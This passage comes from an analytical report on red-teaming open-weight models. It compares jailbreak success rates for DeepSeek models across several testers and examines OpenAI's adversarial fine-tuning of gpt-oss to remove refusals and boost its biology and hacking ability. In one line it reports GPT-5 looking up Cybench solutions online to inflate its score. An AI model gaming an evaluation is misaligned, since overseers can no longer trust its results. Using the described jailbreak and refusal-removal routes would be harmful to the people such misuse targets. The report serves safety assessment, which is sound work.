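Hijacking and jailbreaking endanger different people. A hijacked agent harms the person or company using it, so the hijacking result matters a great deal to a business choosing a model. It has little bearing on misuse by someone who has downloaded the weights, because that person already gives the model its instructions.

### The ranges in the press

Ticong reports that DeepSeek gave detailed harmful answers in 95 to 100% of jailbreak tests, while US models complied in 5 to 12%. NIST's figure for R1-0528 is 94%, just below Ticong's range for DeepSeek, so that range can't cover the overall rates of all three DeepSeek models.

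The ranges most likely cover particular models or kinds of request, while NIST gives one overall rate. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official, offers some support for this. According to the article, CAISI found that one DeepSeek model refused none of CAISI's requests about hacking and internet fraud, which would account for the 100%. NIST's 8% for US models also falls within the range of 5% to 12%.

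The press figures may also be wrong, because Ticong uses 5% and 12% again a few paragraphs later as the rates at which V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in English and in Chinese. NIST's figures are safer to quote, but both pairs show that a well-known technique worked nearly every time on DeepSeek's models and rarely on the US models.

Ticong also writes that CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of using their developers' services. This can't have been true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so CAISI must have tested those two through a hosted service, with whatever filters were active there. In contrast, DeepSeek's hosted filter did not affect its models' results.

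CAISI explained its practice more fully in a later report on another Chinese open-weight model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In that report's safeguard tests, it left the US models' filters on, as the public would use them, and added none to the Chinese models, as someone running the weights would use them. That is a sensible way to compare opportunities for misuse. But if CAISI did the same in 2025, some of the gap between 94% and 8% comes from the closed models' filters rather than from differences in training.

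### The political framing

NIST presented the evaluation as a contest between countries. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI did the evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. The announcement also covers cost, market adoption and political bias, which are irrelevant to whether R1 helps an attacker.

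Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece". He makes uncensored models, so he too has a stake in the argument. He complains that outsiders can't reproduce tests on private benchmarks and that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with open models such as Llama or Mistral. He also says CAISI found no backdoors or spyware in the weights.

The complaint about private benchmarks is reasonable, although publishing the questions would let developers train on them. The complaint about open models is only partly right, because CAISI did include gpt-oss, and the 8% average includes its jailbreak rate. But one American open model is too few to represent open models in general. Cisco's 96% for Llama 3.1 405B suggests that Hartford is right that R1 was not unusual among open models. He doesn't dispute that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily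 safety-trained American ones, and he says this is because DeepSeek spent less on safety training.

Politics may have affected when the test results were released more than the results themselves. In the *Just Security* article, a writer who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release and that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. If so, the US government had evidence on R1 that it did not share while companies were deciding whether to adopt the model.

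### How one model gets rates from 45% to 100%

Two other security companies published results on 31 January 2025. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reports that Enkrypt AI got harmful content in 45% of its tests. Qualys (2025) ran 891 tests on DeepSeek's model, which failed 61% of them. Both companies, like Cisco, sell AI security products.

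| Tester | Version | What the tester did | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI | R1 | Its own set of tests | 45% produced harmful content |
| Qualys | DeepSeek's model | 891 tests across 16 areas | 61% failed |
| DeepSeek | R1 without filter | Jailbreak templates combined at random with its own questions | 85.9% unsafe answers |
| CAISI | R1-0528 | A common jailbreak on overtly malicious requests | 94% answered |
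| Cisco | R1 | A program searching for a jailbreak for each request | 100% jailbroken |

The two lowest rates come from broad collections of tests. Qualys tested 16 areas, including sexual content, where the model did best, and what Qualys calls misalignment, where it did worst. A different mix of areas would change the overall rate even if the model stayed the same.

DeepSeek's 85.9% and Cisco's 100% differ mostly in how hard the attacker tried, and as with Llama, persistence could account for the gap. If every attempt had an independent 85.9% chance of success, one attempt at each of 50 requests would almost never succeed on all 50. With three attempts at each request, the chance of succeeding on a given one would be:

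1 − (1 − 0.859)^3 ≈ 99.7%

The chance of all 50 succeeding would then be about 87%, so DeepSeek's and Cisco's results could reflect equally weak refusals. Cisco's program may not have had to search much anyway, because DeepSeek found that unfiltered R1 failed 65% of HarmBench, apparently without any jailbreak.

The judges differed too. DeepSeek's grader counted a harmless reply to a jailbroken question in R1's favour, whereas Cisco looked for an affirmative answer.

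A search program can also lead its automated grader to overrate how harmful an answer is. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests for the safety research group FAR.AI, describes a program that rewrote a request for help deceiving a doctor into a vague question about a fictional character. The grader rated the answer highly harmful, though it would be of little use to anyone. Cisco had people check its jailbreaks, which should have caught the worst cases, but its post doesn't explain what they checked for.

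Murphy and colleagues tried about a dozen jailbreaks on the full R1 and on closed models. They reported that R1 seemed "somewhat less robust" than the others, a milder verdict than CAISI's, and that the differences varied a lot between jailbreaks. R1 differed most from the others on non-violent crimes such as fraud, vandalism and cybercrime.

### Removing the refusals

Murphy and colleagues also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model derived from R1 and one closed model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness scores of all four from at most 6% to over 80%.

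The refusals trained into the closed models were no harder to remove, so a company that sells fine-tuning can't rely on them. But the researchers had to fine-tune the closed models through the companies' own services, and they point out that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attack on those models. A company can add that filter or stop offering fine-tuning at any time, but DeepSeek can do neither for the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

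The result is indirect evidence about R1 itself, because DeepSeek had given the smaller model no harmlessness training of its own. The full R1 is much larger and would cost more to alter, but nothing in the other tests suggests that its refusals would be harder to remove. Many attackers would have no reason to remove them, since prompts bypassed them so easily.

### Willingness to answer and ability to help

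Security companies often presented R1's compliance as evidence of danger. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, relayed Enkrypt AI's finding that 78% of its cybersecurity tests got R1 to write insecure or malicious code. Enkrypt AI also found that R1 explained in detail how mustard gas reacts with DNA, which the association called "a clear biosecurity threat". Knowing about that reaction doesn't help anyone make or use the gas. It is standard toxicology, and the first chemotherapy drugs were based on a related reaction.

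Tech Monitor describes an experiment in which R1 provided plans for a bioweapon attack. The plans could be accurate or useless, and the account doesn't mention any expert who checked them. In Meta's trial, most teams presumably finished with a plan of some kind, including those without a language model. Meta had specialists grade the plans because producing one was not in itself evidence of capability.

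Even harmfulness scores can fail to reflect whether an answer is any good. Murphy and colleagues made one altered version of the R1-derived model that refused only 1.7% of requests and scored over 93% for harmfulness, the highest of any of their models, including the one they reported as their main result. When they read its output, they found that it had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much worse.

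Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less useful. CAISI counted the relevant details in each of GLM-5.2's answers and found that public jailbreaks often reduced the number. CAISI's announcement didn't include that comparison for R1, so it's unclear how much of the 94% consisted of full, competent help.

Academic groups also mostly tested compliance. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and other reasoning models on established safety benchmarks and against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Wu, Li and Ni (2025) tried seven kinds of attack from HarmBench on DeepSeek's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A company can use such results to judge how much filtering a model needs, but they can't show what an attacker gains from the model's answers.

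### What R1 could do in a cyberattack

CAISI did measure cybersecurity ability directly. In December 2025 it published the original R1's scores in a table beside those of later models. Two of the benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, test hacking. Cybench consists of the 40 capture-the-flag exercises that Zhang and colleagues had used on Llama 3.1 405B, and CVE-Bench tests whether models can exploit publicly known flaws in web applications. The table below also includes SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

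| Tasks solved | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 73.5% |
| CVE-Bench | 26.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| GPQA | 72.6% | 81.3% | 79.3% | 78.8% | 86.9% |

R1 was weak at hacking by the standards of 2025. It solved about a sixth of the Cybench exercises, less than a quarter of GPT-5's total. CAISI later found three instances in which GPT-5 had inflated its score by looking up a Cybench solution online, and none for R1, but three are far too few to explain the difference.

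R1 did much better on science questions, where it trailed Opus 4 by only six points. It did badly on software repair, a harmless task that gives a model no reason to refuse. This suggests that R1's weakness was long tasks that involve running commands and reacting to the results, rather than a lack of knowledge or a reluctance to hack. If so, R1 may have been more useful to a person asking it questions than as an autonomous attacker.

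The scores are minimums, as with Llama. CAISI's results don't show what R1 could do after an attacker had trained it on hacking or connected it to a specialised attack program. Further training by DeepSeek raised the scores quickly. R1-0528, released four months after the original, solved twice as many Cybench exercises, so comparisons with "R1" need to specify the version.

In Cisco's test, R1 refused harmful requests about as often as Llama and far less often than o1-preview. In CAISI's test, it was much worse at hacking than GPT-5 and Opus 4. R1 was therefore more likely to comply with harmful requests than the best closed models, but less capable. Compliance may matter more to a criminal with no skills, because even a modest model that always answers can write a convincing phishing email. It would have made little difference in an attack on a well-defended network.

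### Biology and chemistry

There is much less outside evidence on R1 in biology and chemistry. R1's GPQA score shows that it knew a good deal of science, but GPQA is a multiple-choice exam and doesn't test laboratory work or planning. Shanghai AI Lab tested R1-0528, but drew one cautious conclusion about biology and chemistry for most of the 18 models it tested. OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss also provide evidence on R1, because they included R1-0528 as a comparison.

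None of these groups compared volunteers using R1 with people who had only the internet. The closest evidence is Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which o4-mini and other American models gave novices at most modest help. R1 would probably not have helped them much more, since even R1-0528 scored below o4-mini on science questions. It might have been more useful for written planning, or to people with some training. It would also have answered the dangerous questions that the trial's harmless tasks left out.

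So there is good evidence that R1 would discuss weapons, but very little evidence about whether its answers would be useful. Governments and companies deciding how much to worry about R1 have had to rely on exam scores and inferences from other models.

### Whether the safeguards improved

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested another DeepSeek model, the newer open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent it requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro refused all of them when asked directly, but under each of three jailbreaks it answered 98% to 100% of the requests in every area.

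None of the jailbreaks took much skill. Struppek and colleagues estimated that the three took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was also the most successful, at 100%. Somebody had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted it on social media, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro.

V4-Pro may well be better than R1 at refusing plain requests, but the available figures can't show by how much. V4-Pro had a perfect record on FAR.AI's direct requests, whereas R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's direct questions. But DeepSeek's questions covered 28 kinds of harm, many of them mild or ambiguous, while FAR.AI asked about the subjects that a developer is most likely to have trained a model to refuse. The R1-derived model that Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned had also refused almost everything before fine-tuning.

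There is no sign of progress against jailbreaks from R1 to V4-Pro. R1's jailbreak rates were already so high that V4-Pro could hardly have done worse, and it did not do noticeably better. Its failure to block a jailbreak that was already public is especially significant, because DeepSeek could have trained the model against it.

Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own paid interface rather than a downloaded copy. In its September 2025 safety report, DeepSeek had claimed that its hosted filter cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreak from 85.9% to 4.3%. If the filter was not running on this interface, DeepSeek's filtered figures never applied to developers who pay for access. If it was running, it failed almost completely, and the figures don't hold up against attackers whom DeepSeek didn't choose.

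The test also partly measured ability. Jailbroken V4-Pro kept nearly all of its usual performance on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, whereas one of FAR.AI's earlier attempts had damaged the R1-derived model. This makes it much harder to dismiss V4-Pro's answers as fluent nonsense. But the test did not measure uplift, because nobody checked whether a person would have got further with V4-Pro than with a search engine.

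V4-Pro could also help an attacker more than R1 could. In CAISI's tests, it scored 90% on the hardest GPQA questions and 32% on a difficult set of capture-the-flag exercises, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%. The 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the exercises.

Other developers have got further with refusals. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 as DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which they claim blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, so open-weight models need not be as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek's. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI had it build working exploits as an agent without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone running the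 weights can remove the refusals.

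## gpt-oss: OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning test

DeepSeek tested R1 only in the form it released, while OpenAI also tested what an attacker might turn gpt-oss into. Before the August 2025 release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, and then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning. The more general term is adversarial fine-tuning, meaning further training that simulates an attacker.

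OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues leave the final decision to that group's review, which also considers factors such as the available safeguards. They published their measurements in some detail, but OpenAI has not published the standard it judged them against.

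### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The attacker in the test is technically skilled, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data on a harmful subject, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time. However, the attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This restriction makes sense because anyone who could would gain little from the release.

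The two kinds of attacker are less different than they sound. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At a rental price of $2 an hour, for example, that would cost about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. A company training its first model would spend much more on failed experiments, data and staff, so the imagined attacker mostly lacks expertise.

In some ways OpenAI was better placed than this attacker. It used in-house data and the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models. Few criminals could have matched that in 2025. But an attacker who downloads the weights can wait for better methods and cheaper processors, while OpenAI had to finish testing before the release.

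The test also leaves out people with more money than the imagined attacker, including some who mean no harm. METR, one of the outside reviewers, gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the result, which others then build on. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider that case.

### How the training worked

Wallace and colleagues first removed nearly all the refusals with an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts.

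OpenAI then trained the model for each subject separately. For biology, it taught the model to use a web browser, alternating between reasoning, searching and reading what it found, because its earlier work had shown that browsing raises biology scores considerably. The training questions came from public biology datasets and in-house ones, some of which it developed with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents.

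In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find the errors. They note that assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice would have.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises at high-school, college and unclassified difficulty levels, keeping the professional ones for the final test. The model could run commands on a computer with standard security tools and browse the web. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating.

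OpenAI did not run this test for the third danger its framework tracks, AI that speeds up AI research. It judged gpt-oss to be far from the framework's High level in this area and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

### The Gryphon test, before and after

The biology test Gryphon Free Response shows why OpenAI tested gpt-oss with adversarial fine-tuning. Test takers write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and an automated grader marks the answers against detailed rubrics. Human experts score about 20%.

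The released gpt-oss scored 0. On a test like this, a model's score depends on two things:

score = share of questions answered × average mark on the questions answered

The released gpt-oss refused, so it would have scored 0 whether its average mark would have been 5% or 70%.

The released gpt-oss model scored zero on questions about biological threats, 20 percentage points below human experts. After OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals and continued the training, the model passed the expert score. Reporting only the released model's score would have been accurate but badly misleading, because someone who downloaded the weights and removed the refusals would have had a model that beat experts on the same test.

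Outscoring the experts is less impressive than it sounds, because their score of 20% suggests that the marking lists reward long, complete answers, which language models produce more easily than busy people do. The result shows that the model could write a lot of relevant material, but it doesn't show that a reader could act on it.

Gryphon was also the only biology test on which the released model refused much. The others ask harmless questions about laboratory work, so testing only the released model would have given roughly the right results on them. Testing only that version is most misleading on openly hazardous questions, which matter most.

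### Results in biology

The table compares the retrained gpt-oss and o3 with human experts. The virology scores come from OpenAI's model card, which includes one test that Wallace and colleagues replaced in their paper.

| Test | Human experts | Retrained gpt-oss | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on biological threats) | About 20% | Above | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | 40% on average | Above | Above |
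| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice, on things people learn by experience) | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA (108 questions on errors in published protocols) | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a higher benchmark | Below both | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench (52 questions on errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Below |

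A "strong expert" here is one at the 80th percentile of the group. OpenAI describes the 54% on ProtocolQA inconsistently, as the 80th-percentile score in the paper and as the experts' consensus in the model card. Both models also scored below the median expert, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

The retrained model scored below o3 on four of the five tests. On the fifth, tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues write that it scored one point higher, but their chart and the model card show o3 ahead. Either way, a gap that small is within the noise.

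The two protocol tests are OpenAI's best evidence. The researchers had trained the model specifically to find errors in protocols, and it still could not match the median expert. This is stronger evidence than the same failure by the released model would have been. TroubleshootingBench is particularly useful because scientists wrote its questions from protocols they had used themselves, which are not available online, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

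Still, these tests are small. Only 12 experts set the standard on TroubleshootingBench, so the 80th percentile is close to the third-highest score. If a model scored 30% on the benchmark's 52 questions, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way, a range that includes the expert score.

Wallace and colleagues also had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer. This made no difference on the tacit knowledge test, the only biology test for which they report the effect. They attribute most of the gain in biology to removing the refusals and adding the browser, and less to the specialist training, which was the expensive part.

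This finding partly supports OpenAI's assurance. It suggests that gpt-oss already performed nearly as well as this kind of training could make it, so a well-funded attacker would not gain much more. But it also weakens the assurance, because an attacker with a small budget could get most of the same benefit. Removing refusals is cheap, and gpt-oss could already use a browser.

### Why o3 is a weak reassurance

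Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained gpt-oss "underperforms" o3, a model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The reassurance therefore depends on both gpt-oss being weaker than o3 and o3 being safely below High.

Outside tests weaken the claim that the retrained gpt-oss underperforms o3 in biology. SecureBio, the non-profit that also reviewed the method, worked with OpenAI to run four more tests, covering knowledge of dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and niche expertise. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3. The paper reports this in its main text, but the abstract mentions only that the model underperforms o3.

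In the model card, OpenAI describes SecureBio's findings differently, saying that the retrained model "remained below" o3 in overall reliability and depth. Both descriptions can be right, because the model card covers a wider set of work, including longer design tasks and attempts by people to misuse the model. A model can match another on short questions and fall behind on long ones. The short tests were also small. The virology test had 101 questions, so a score of 40% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The short tests can't establish that the two models are equal, but they make it hard to claim that the retrained model is well below o3.

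The second part is weaker still. METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold because it had beaten the expert standard on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. METR adds in a note that o3 also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced with gpt-oss. METR presumably used the 63% standard for tacit knowledge, since no model reached 80%.

By that count, the retrained gpt-oss beat the experts on the same three tests as o3 and failed on the same two. The finding that it was slightly weaker than o3 is much less reassuring than it sounds to someone who pictures o3 as an ordinary chatbot, because o3 already outscored experts on most of the tests OpenAI was using.

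Independent results are consistent with this. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight sets of biology questions and found that o3 scored about twice as well as experts on a text-only virology test. SecureBio has since reported that, among models from nine companies, the leading ones have passed its human-expert baselines.

OpenAI also had a more useful model for comparison, ChatGPT Agent, which it had released less than three weeks before gpt-oss and treated as High in biology and chemistry. Wallace and colleagues mention this but leave ChatGPT Agent out of their biology comparison. Including it would have shown how far the retrained gpt-oss fell short of a model treated as High, whereas the comparison with o3 shows only that it resembled a model just below that level.

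The best argument that o3 was below High comes from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which novices with access to several models, including o3, got at most modest help with practical work. But o3 was also one of the models in the screen-based study, where novices using the models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The trial supports OpenAI if High capability means helping novices with bench work, but the screen-based study counts against it if help with planning and problem-solving is enough.

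Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* that there was a 25% chance gpt-oss would turn out to meet OpenAI's High threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He put the chance for o3 at 35%. He nevertheless thought that releasing gpt-oss would save lives in the long run. His percentages are personal estimates, but they reasonably reflect how uncertain the evidence is.

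### Results in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity result is easier to believe, partly because o3 is a more useful comparison there. OpenAI considered o3 well below High in cybersecurity, so a model that doesn't beat o3 is further from reaching that level.

The retrained model scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional capture-the-flag exercises. The retraining had raised its score slightly, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, a standard that is easier to meet than the single attempt Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B.

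OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to plan and carry out a whole operation. In the hardest, the model had to move between several machines belonging to an online shop. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded when the researchers supplied a rough plan, but the model card reports that none did. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card's are for the released one, which might explain the difference.

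A score of 0% shows that the models lacked important skills, but not how close they came to succeeding. It also can't rank them, because the ranges were too hard for all of them. OpenAI ran 30 trials, and 30 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10% per attempt.

Two of the changes that helped in biology, removing refusals and adding web browsing, did not help in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained model could browse the web but didn't try to in 74% of its attempts at the exercises, and browsing gave it useful information in only 4%. Most of its failures had causes that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools, and giving up too early on approaches that were working.

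Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and had it propose several next steps and choose the best. Nothing they tried raised the score by more than four percentage points.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker who fails can try again, so Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional exercises. They fitted this curve to its results:

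share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how independent repeated attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts give the same chance of success as 10 independent ones, because the model keeps making the same mistakes. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts.

That number is very sensitive to α. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10%. The model would need 14 tries to reach 75% if attempts were independent, about 173 with α at 0.5, and about 630 with α at 0.4. OpenAI's model card mentions 16 attempts per exercise, so the researchers probably had to extend the curve far beyond their data. According to their chart's caption, the target is 50% and reaching it would take hundreds of attempts, which doesn't fit well with 367 for 75%. The estimate is best read as perhaps hundreds of attempts.

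Whether an attacker could make hundreds of attempts depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could do so when searching open-source code for flaws, because the work happens on the attacker's own machines. On a live network, hundreds of failed break-in attempts would probably set off alarms, so an attacker trying to go unnoticed could not make that many.

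### METR's review

METR reviewed the method before the release under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish its account of the review. METR states that this process did not change its conclusions. It made one material edit, removing a mention of differences between the draft and published papers because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The removed passage concerned OpenAI's criteria for High capability, so readers know that the two versions differed on that subject but not how.

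The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI asked METR for recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the training or the tests, and were feasible for OpenAI to carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. The first results METR saw came from an earlier experiment in which OpenAI had applied the same method to o4-mini, one of its closed models, rather than to gpt-oss.

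METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Its table shows how many it considers OpenAI to have carried out:

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more of the model's ability | 7 | 5 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 |
| Ways of reducing the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR also writes that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, one more than in the table. The extra one is probably a request for clear criteria for High capability, which METR calls partly addressed but doesn't count as carried out. METR cites the model card for this figure, but the card gives only combined totals for all the reviewers, so OpenAI may have told METR directly.

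METR asked OpenAI to recheck ProtocolQA, and an earlier version of the test turned out to have overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models. At METR's suggestion, it also added the training data on protocols containing errors. These changes improved the reliability of the test that contributed most to gpt-oss being rated below High.

OpenAI turned down other useful ideas, including one reviewer's proposal to measure what an attacker could do with a strong closed model and an open one together, using the open model only for questions that the closed one refused. A real attacker might well do this. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little about truly malicious tasks. That's a fair point about the existing tests, but it means OpenAI didn't measure the combination.

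METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six urgent recommendations, which amounts to qualified approval of the method. METR did not say whether it agreed that gpt-oss was below High, and it would have struggled to judge this without knowing where the threshold was.

### A threshold that outsiders can't check

OpenAI's definition of High in biology depends on "meaningful" help to novices, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI could count a first-year biology student as a novice or not. It could count help as "meaningful" if it raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, or only if it raises it to 20%.

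METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert standards a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means fixing it before seeing the results, so that it can't be changed afterwards. But OpenAI didn't tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them, or how the pre-registration worked.

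There is a reasonable case for using judgement, because any fixed list of scores would soon be out of date and a model can do well on a test without being dangerous. OpenAI had also shown it was willing to apply the label, since it had just treated ChatGPT Agent as High. As a compromise, METR suggested that OpenAI update its thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that relies on them.

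Judging by the published material, OpenAI's decision seems to have depended heavily on protocols. OpenAI kept ProtocolQA as a required part of its assessment, against the advice of a reviewer who thought it covered real-world troubleshooting too poorly to be part of the threshold. In the model card, OpenAI says that gpt-oss did not meet its indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging, and that a model that can't read images is of limited use in a laboratory. Without ProtocolQA, both o3 and the retrained gpt-oss would have beaten an expert standard on every remaining test of the original four.

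OpenAI's standards also don't match its definition. The definition is about novices, but the tests compare the model with experts who have doctorates. A novice could get a lot of help from a model that finds fewer errors than an expert does, and a model that beats experts on written questions may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. An uplift trial with novices would have tested the definition directly, but OpenAI did not report one for gpt-oss.

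The published criteria are too vague for anyone to refute the assurance. If an outside group retrained gpt-oss and it beat the experts on every test, OpenAI could still maintain that the model was below High. The vagueness also makes the assurance less informative, because an outsider learns little more from "did not reach High capability" than that OpenAI looked at the results and was not too worried.

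### What the researchers did not try

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model because their training data was fairly small and covered the necessary skills unevenly. For example, the hacking exercises included plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software.

Their tools were also simple, little more than a browser and a command line. They cite Singer and colleagues, who found that models that almost always failed to attack a network often succeeded when they used a program called Incalmo. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, so a program that handled both might have helped it a great deal. The lack of such a program is probably the most serious gap in the cybersecurity result.

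The test also included no further pre-training. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's pre-training text and roughly halved the amount used from several other biology datasets. An attacker could try to restore the missing knowledge through further pre-training.

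The researchers have some evidence that restoring the biology datasets OpenAI had cut in half would not easily make gpt-oss more capable. They removed the refusals from o4-mini, which has about the same general ability as gpt-oss but was trained on the full datasets, and it did no better on the biology tests. They did not try adding back the documents that the filter had removed, which they list as something that might raise the model's abilities further.

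The assurance also covers chemistry, where the evidence is thin. Some of the training questions were about chemistry, but every test of hazardous knowledge that OpenAI reports for the retrained model is about biology. OpenAI doesn't argue that a model would be about as capable in chemistry as in biology, or present any results that would support this, though it may be a reasonable expectation.

### Attempts to repeat the test

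None of the outside work covered here repeats OpenAI's test or tries to exceed its results by training gpt-oss harder in biology or hacking. Someone may have tried without publishing, since an attacker would have no reason to announce it and a company or government might keep the results private.

The paper has since appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, with a slightly different claim at the end of its abstract. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the 2026 version, they wrote that the results had led them to believe the net new harm was limited. Conference reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, but don't normally repeat its experiments.

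Repeating the test exactly would be very difficult because OpenAI has not released the retrained model, the in-house training data or its training system. It described the procedure only in outline to avoid helping attackers. The tacit knowledge questions are unpublished, which keeps models from memorizing them but means outsiders cannot run that test.

A partial repeat of OpenAI's test is more realistic. The weights of gpt-oss are public, and so are many of the biology datasets and hacking exercises that OpenAI trained on. A university group could remove the refusals, connect the model to a program like Incalmo, and run it on simulated networks for far less than $1 million. If the model then completed some of the operations, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had underestimated what it could do in a cyberattack.

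## gpt-oss: the claim that it added little to what was already available

OpenAI's second claim was that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. This is a claim about marginal risk, because it compares gpt-oss with the open-weight models an attacker could already download in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could not intervene after releasing gpt-oss.

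OpenAI claims only that gpt-oss did not add a significant amount of new biological capability, and accepts that it may have added a small amount. The claim does not cover cybersecurity, where OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 but not with other open-weight models. OpenAI therefore published no evidence on whether gpt-oss advanced the hacking ability of open-weight models.

### Test by test

OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. Partway through the work, two other Chinese companies released strong open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and OpenAI added both to the comparison. In its model card, OpenAI relies on these two models to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell during testing, although the model itself had not become safer.

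| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on biological threats) | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | Significantly better than its competitors |
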